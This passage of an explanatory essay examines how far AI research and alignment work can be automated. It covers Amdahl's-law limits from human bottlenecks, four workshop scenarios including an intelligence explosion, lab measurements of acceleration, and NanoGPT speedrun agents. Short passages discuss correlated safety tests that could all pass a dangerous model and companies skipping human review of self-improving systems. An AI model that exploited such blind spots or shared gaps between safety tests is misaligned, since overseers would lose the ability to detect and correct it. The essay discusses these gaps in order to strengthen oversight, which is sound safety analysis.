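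The test of general abilities was also too weak. It could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and the winning methods for five failures lowered instruction-following by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that its methods preserved general ability. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and changed the claim to "largely preserving" general ability.

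So the claim is well supported for known failures with usable tests. Agents can easily produce and try ideas, and better tests would make their results more useful. But both studies used problems that already had a score, so they can't show that ideas are no longer scarce elsewhere in alignment research. Neither study measured how long people spent on the tests or how much another week of that work would have improved the results. A direct comparison would give one group more agents and another better tests, then try both groups' methods on a problem neither had seen.

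Designing the evaluation may also be the hardest part to get right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm. They have to use indirect tests and judge what a good score means, and they can be consistently wrong about this without finding out.

Several good scores may also be less reassuring than they seem. Suppose each of three tests would pass a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three would pass it once in 1,000 times, but if they have the same blind spot, it could be once in ten. The checks in the August study may share blind spots, because Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code and judged the audits.

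Some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too minor in earlier models to seem worth measuring. Chen and colleagues note that without a test, agents have nothing to optimise. Somebody needs an idea of what might go wrong before anyone can design an evaluation.

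## How much of the work can pass to machines

If agents take over the ideas and experiments while people go on designing the tests, the tests will take up a growing share of every project. A rule from computer science called Amdahl's law shows how much that slows the whole. Suppose the contract project takes 100 working days, and agents can do 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight, but people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 28 days and goes 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share $p$ of the original time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

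$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Even if agents did their work instantly, people's 20 days of work would remain, so the 100-day project could be at most five times faster. If agents can do 95 of the 100 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days. That is 6.9 times faster, and the limit rises to 20 times.

Because $p$ is a share of time, counting tasks or lines of code doesn't measure it. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing that code may have been much less than 80% of the work.

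In the first example, people's work takes 20 of the remaining 28 days. Doubling the agents' speed again would save four days, while halving the time people take would save ten. Anthropic has run into similar limits outside code review. Its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

The formula treats the human part as fixed, which is doubtful in research. If agents learn to do half of people's 20 days of work, again ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. This is 5.3 times faster than at the start, which exceeds the supposed limit of five. But if the agents produce so much that checking it doubles the human part to 40 days, the project takes 48 days and is only 2.1 times faster than at the start.

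### Four models of automated research

Experts at the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe kept talking past one another because they made different assumptions about the human part. The workshop report sets out four models:

| Model | What happens to research | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work, and each advance speeds up the next | Less and less, until they hardly take part in the research or understand it |
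| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of the work, but the results are too meagre to keep progress going | Less of the research, although capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks but can't do others, such as inventing research programmes or running data centres | The remaining tasks, which hold progress to a manageable pace |
| Expanding pie | AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of work | The new work, so they stay central even if progress is very fast |

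The difference between an explosion and a fizzle comes down to whether discoveries get harder to make faster than the researchers get better. A standard economic model of research, which METR uses in a study of AI agents, puts the growth rate of a technology's efficiency $A$ at

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ measures how quickly further gains become harder to find. When AI does the research, $R$ itself rises with $A$. If it rises as $A^k$, the growth rate is $A^{k-\beta}$. With $k = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%, and progress keeps accelerating. With $\beta = 0.8$, every doubling lowers it by 19%. Nobody knows either number for AI research as a whole.

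Early data may fit several models equally well. For example, machines might eventually do all the work, or they might get stuck at 80%. If machines are ten times faster than people, research in either case goes 1.2 times faster when they do 20% of the work and 1.8 times faster when they do half. The two cases would look the same until the machines' share reached 80%.

People on each side can also explain away results that don't suit them. In 2025 the leading models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the screen. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expected slow progress can reply that these were the tasks that were easy to describe and assess. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to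 detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

One proposal is to track AI's progress through four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing them, and setting the direction of research. Workshop participants knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, but researchers have since built tests that cover parts of them, such as TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Full automation requires AI to set the direction of research, and clear evidence about that ability may arrive only shortly before full automation does. The time AI takes to get from each level to the next could give some earlier warning.

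Anthropic describes its own history as a similar series of steps. Its staff first wrote everything themselves, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The next step, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, would be an AI system that designs and trains its own successor.

If the expanding-pie model is right, researchers will keep moving into work that AI can't yet do, and a company could check whether this happens. At OpenAI, the documented effort researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved there from other work. This fits the model, but the increase was fastest after the July breach at Hugging Face, and the breach would have drawn people into safety work anyway.

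### What the laboratories have measured

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, AI had written more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed a person's input. People were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

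Google DeepMind tracks its models with an index based on 92 tests. From April, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the finding of "no significant acceleration" does not rule out a real speed-up. The company also surveyed 12 senior staff, a small group. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

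In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement lay behind its faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). His statement may be compatible with the earlier one, though it sounds like a reversal. He was also talking about models released after Argon and gave much of the credit to investments from six or seven months earlier, as Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports. OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI accelerates the development of later AI, while Anthropic reserves it for a system that develops its successor without people. Google DeepMind could be speeding up its work a good deal with AI without having a system of the kind Anthropic describes. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements,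 so the October report remains the better evidence, though it's now two months old.

The blogger thezvi summarises a higher estimate, from METR's investigation of Anthropic, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Google DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of that range, although the two estimates use different indexes and periods. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the released models alone would show less acceleration.

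METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. That analysis was probably the most useful part for anyone choosing between the four models. If AI's help alone had doubled the speed of research, Amdahl's law would imply that machines had taken over at least half of the original working time. But capabilities also depend on computing power, so a doubling in their rate of growth doesn't show that research work goes twice as fast.

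Direct measurements of people's productivity vary even more. In a survey, Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the public knew almost nothing about how the company ran it. At OpenAI, researchers said they would give up 40% of their team to keep coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents really do the work of 100 without them, each gets about 1.7 times as much done.

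Such estimates can be badly wrong, so METR (2026) ran an experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Developers who had also taken part in an earlier round needed an estimated 18% less time with the AI tools of late 2025, though the true figure could be anything from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed an estimated 4% less. METR warns that the real gain could be much higher, because the experiment left out some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. The tools tested are now about a year old.

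OpenAI's figures from November suggest why it is hard to give a single number for how much of the work agents can do. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But in October, although agents did well at monitoring training runs, they managed to launch one only 35% of the time and completed only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, so a project that needs all three still needs a person.

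### What agents added to a public contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a rare public example of people and AI agents doing AI research on the same problem. METR classified the 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, but METR rated none as a deep idea. One agent found that the software had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

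Four cases can't show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, because recent records set by people looked much the same. Nobody published how many attempts failed, how much the agents' computing cost, or how closely the human partners directed them.

METR's own runs with six models are easier to interpret, because METR compared what the agents achieved with what the same money would buy in human labour. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a further 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent usually finds its gains early and then levels off, while people's progress has been fairly steady. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two achieve equal gains, and below it the agent achieves more for the same money.

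The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. For $3,300, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3%, as much as people would have gained for the same money. METR estimates that people's work on the contest has been worth about $250,000, far more than any of these horizons.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if the gain costs $10,000. METR's set-up was also wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. Better models have appeared since.

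The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The human contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas rather than computing power. Running an agent twice doesn't help much if both runs find the same kind of improvement. A sensible team would use the agent until its gains cost more than a person's, then pay the person. If agents' progress stops levelling off before people's does, people will no longer be better value at any budget, and this kind of work will have passed to machines.

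### Incremental work and research judgment

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because judgment doesn't improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems build their successors, computing power determines the pace of progress, and people move mostly into oversight. Favaro and Clark consider the first unlikely, because none of the trends they measure has started to flatten, and think the evidence points to the second.

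They argue that progress depends less on brilliant ideas than people suppose. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. So even if AI never acquires good research judgment, people could spend nearly all their time setting direction while machines did the rest.

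The NanoGPT records support part of this argument. METR attributes a 21-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate changes, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. But some shallow changes relied on deep work done elsewhere. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a new software library written by other people. The deeper ideas also included Muon, an optimizer that developers later used in much larger models, so its effect on the NanoGPT records understates its value.

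Favaro and Clark also write that acceleration would compound even if AI systems lacked research judgment. Amdahl's law limits how far that could go. If setting directions took 5% of the original time and people still did all of that work, research could speed up at most twentyfold. Progress could accelerate beyond that only if the human part kept shrinking or people became better at choosing directions.

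Whether the human part can keep shrinking depends largely on whether machines can learn judgment. Favaro and Clark suspect that AI will eventually learn it, just as it learned to explain jokes and solve riddles after failing at first. The rapid gains on TasteVal also suggest this. iXBT reports that the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a report in October, and that those interviewed expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. They see unreleased models, but their employers benefit from high expectations.

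Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a widening gap between tasks whose results a machine can verify and open-ended ones. If they are right, rapid gains in coding are weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose research problems. The shadow evaluations, on which Kapoor also worked, fit this account, since the agents did the engineering well but failed when they had no score to follow. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because agents did badly at writing code that runs finished models, even though such code is fairly easy to test.

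One reason to expect models' judgment to improve is that the outcome of an experiment shows whether it was worth running. A company that keeps records of its researchers' experiments and their results could train a model on them. This should work best where experiments are cheap. METR points out that developers may not know whether a new method helps the largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on training, so lessons about the most important choices would accumulate slowly. But people face the same shortage of evidence, and a model could learn from every laboratory project at once.

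### Improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that developers build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments, instead of AI that improves itself alone. They argue that this would be faster and safer, because people would contribute what machines lack and would understand the results.

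A developer who took co-improvement seriously would train and test models differently. TasteVal and the NanoGPT runs measure what an agent achieves alone, so a model can score better without becoming easier to work with. A test of co-improvement would measure what a researcher and a model achieve together, and whether the researcher could explain the result afterwards. METR has described the first half of such a test, which would compare people, agents and mixed teams on the same budget, but hasn't run it. Mixed teams should do at least as well as either people or agents alone if people use the agents wisely. In earlier research, some developers worked more slowly with AI, which suggests that people don't always use it wisely.

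Clark wonders whether Weston and Foerster are describing a world that is unlikely to exist. If machines become better than people at every part of research, a human partner will eventually slow the team down, and the argument from speed will fail. The argument from safety could still hold, but people would then take part in the research because others had decided they should.

### Keeping a role by choice

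How much work people should hand to machines is a separate question from how much machines will be able to do. Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep human oversight of self-improvement because of concern about losing control as systems become more capable (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). This reason for involving people becomes stronger as machines improve, while a reason based on people's greater skill becomes weaker.

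Amdahl's law also shows how much such a role would slow the project. Suppose machines could do the whole 100-day project in a day. If the company requires people to keep two of the original days to examine the results and decide whether to continue, the project takes almost three days, so it goes about 34 times faster than before instead of 100. Even two days might be too few for people to understand a day of the machines' work.

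A rival that skipped the examination would finish in a third of the time. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Keeping people involved would therefore be easier for a company if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but says nobody yet has a reliable way to check. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead.

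The human part takes even longer if the public has a say. Favaro and Clark note that no amount of intelligence can make an election happen sooner than a constitution allows. A vote on whether to continue could add months to work that machines might finish in days.
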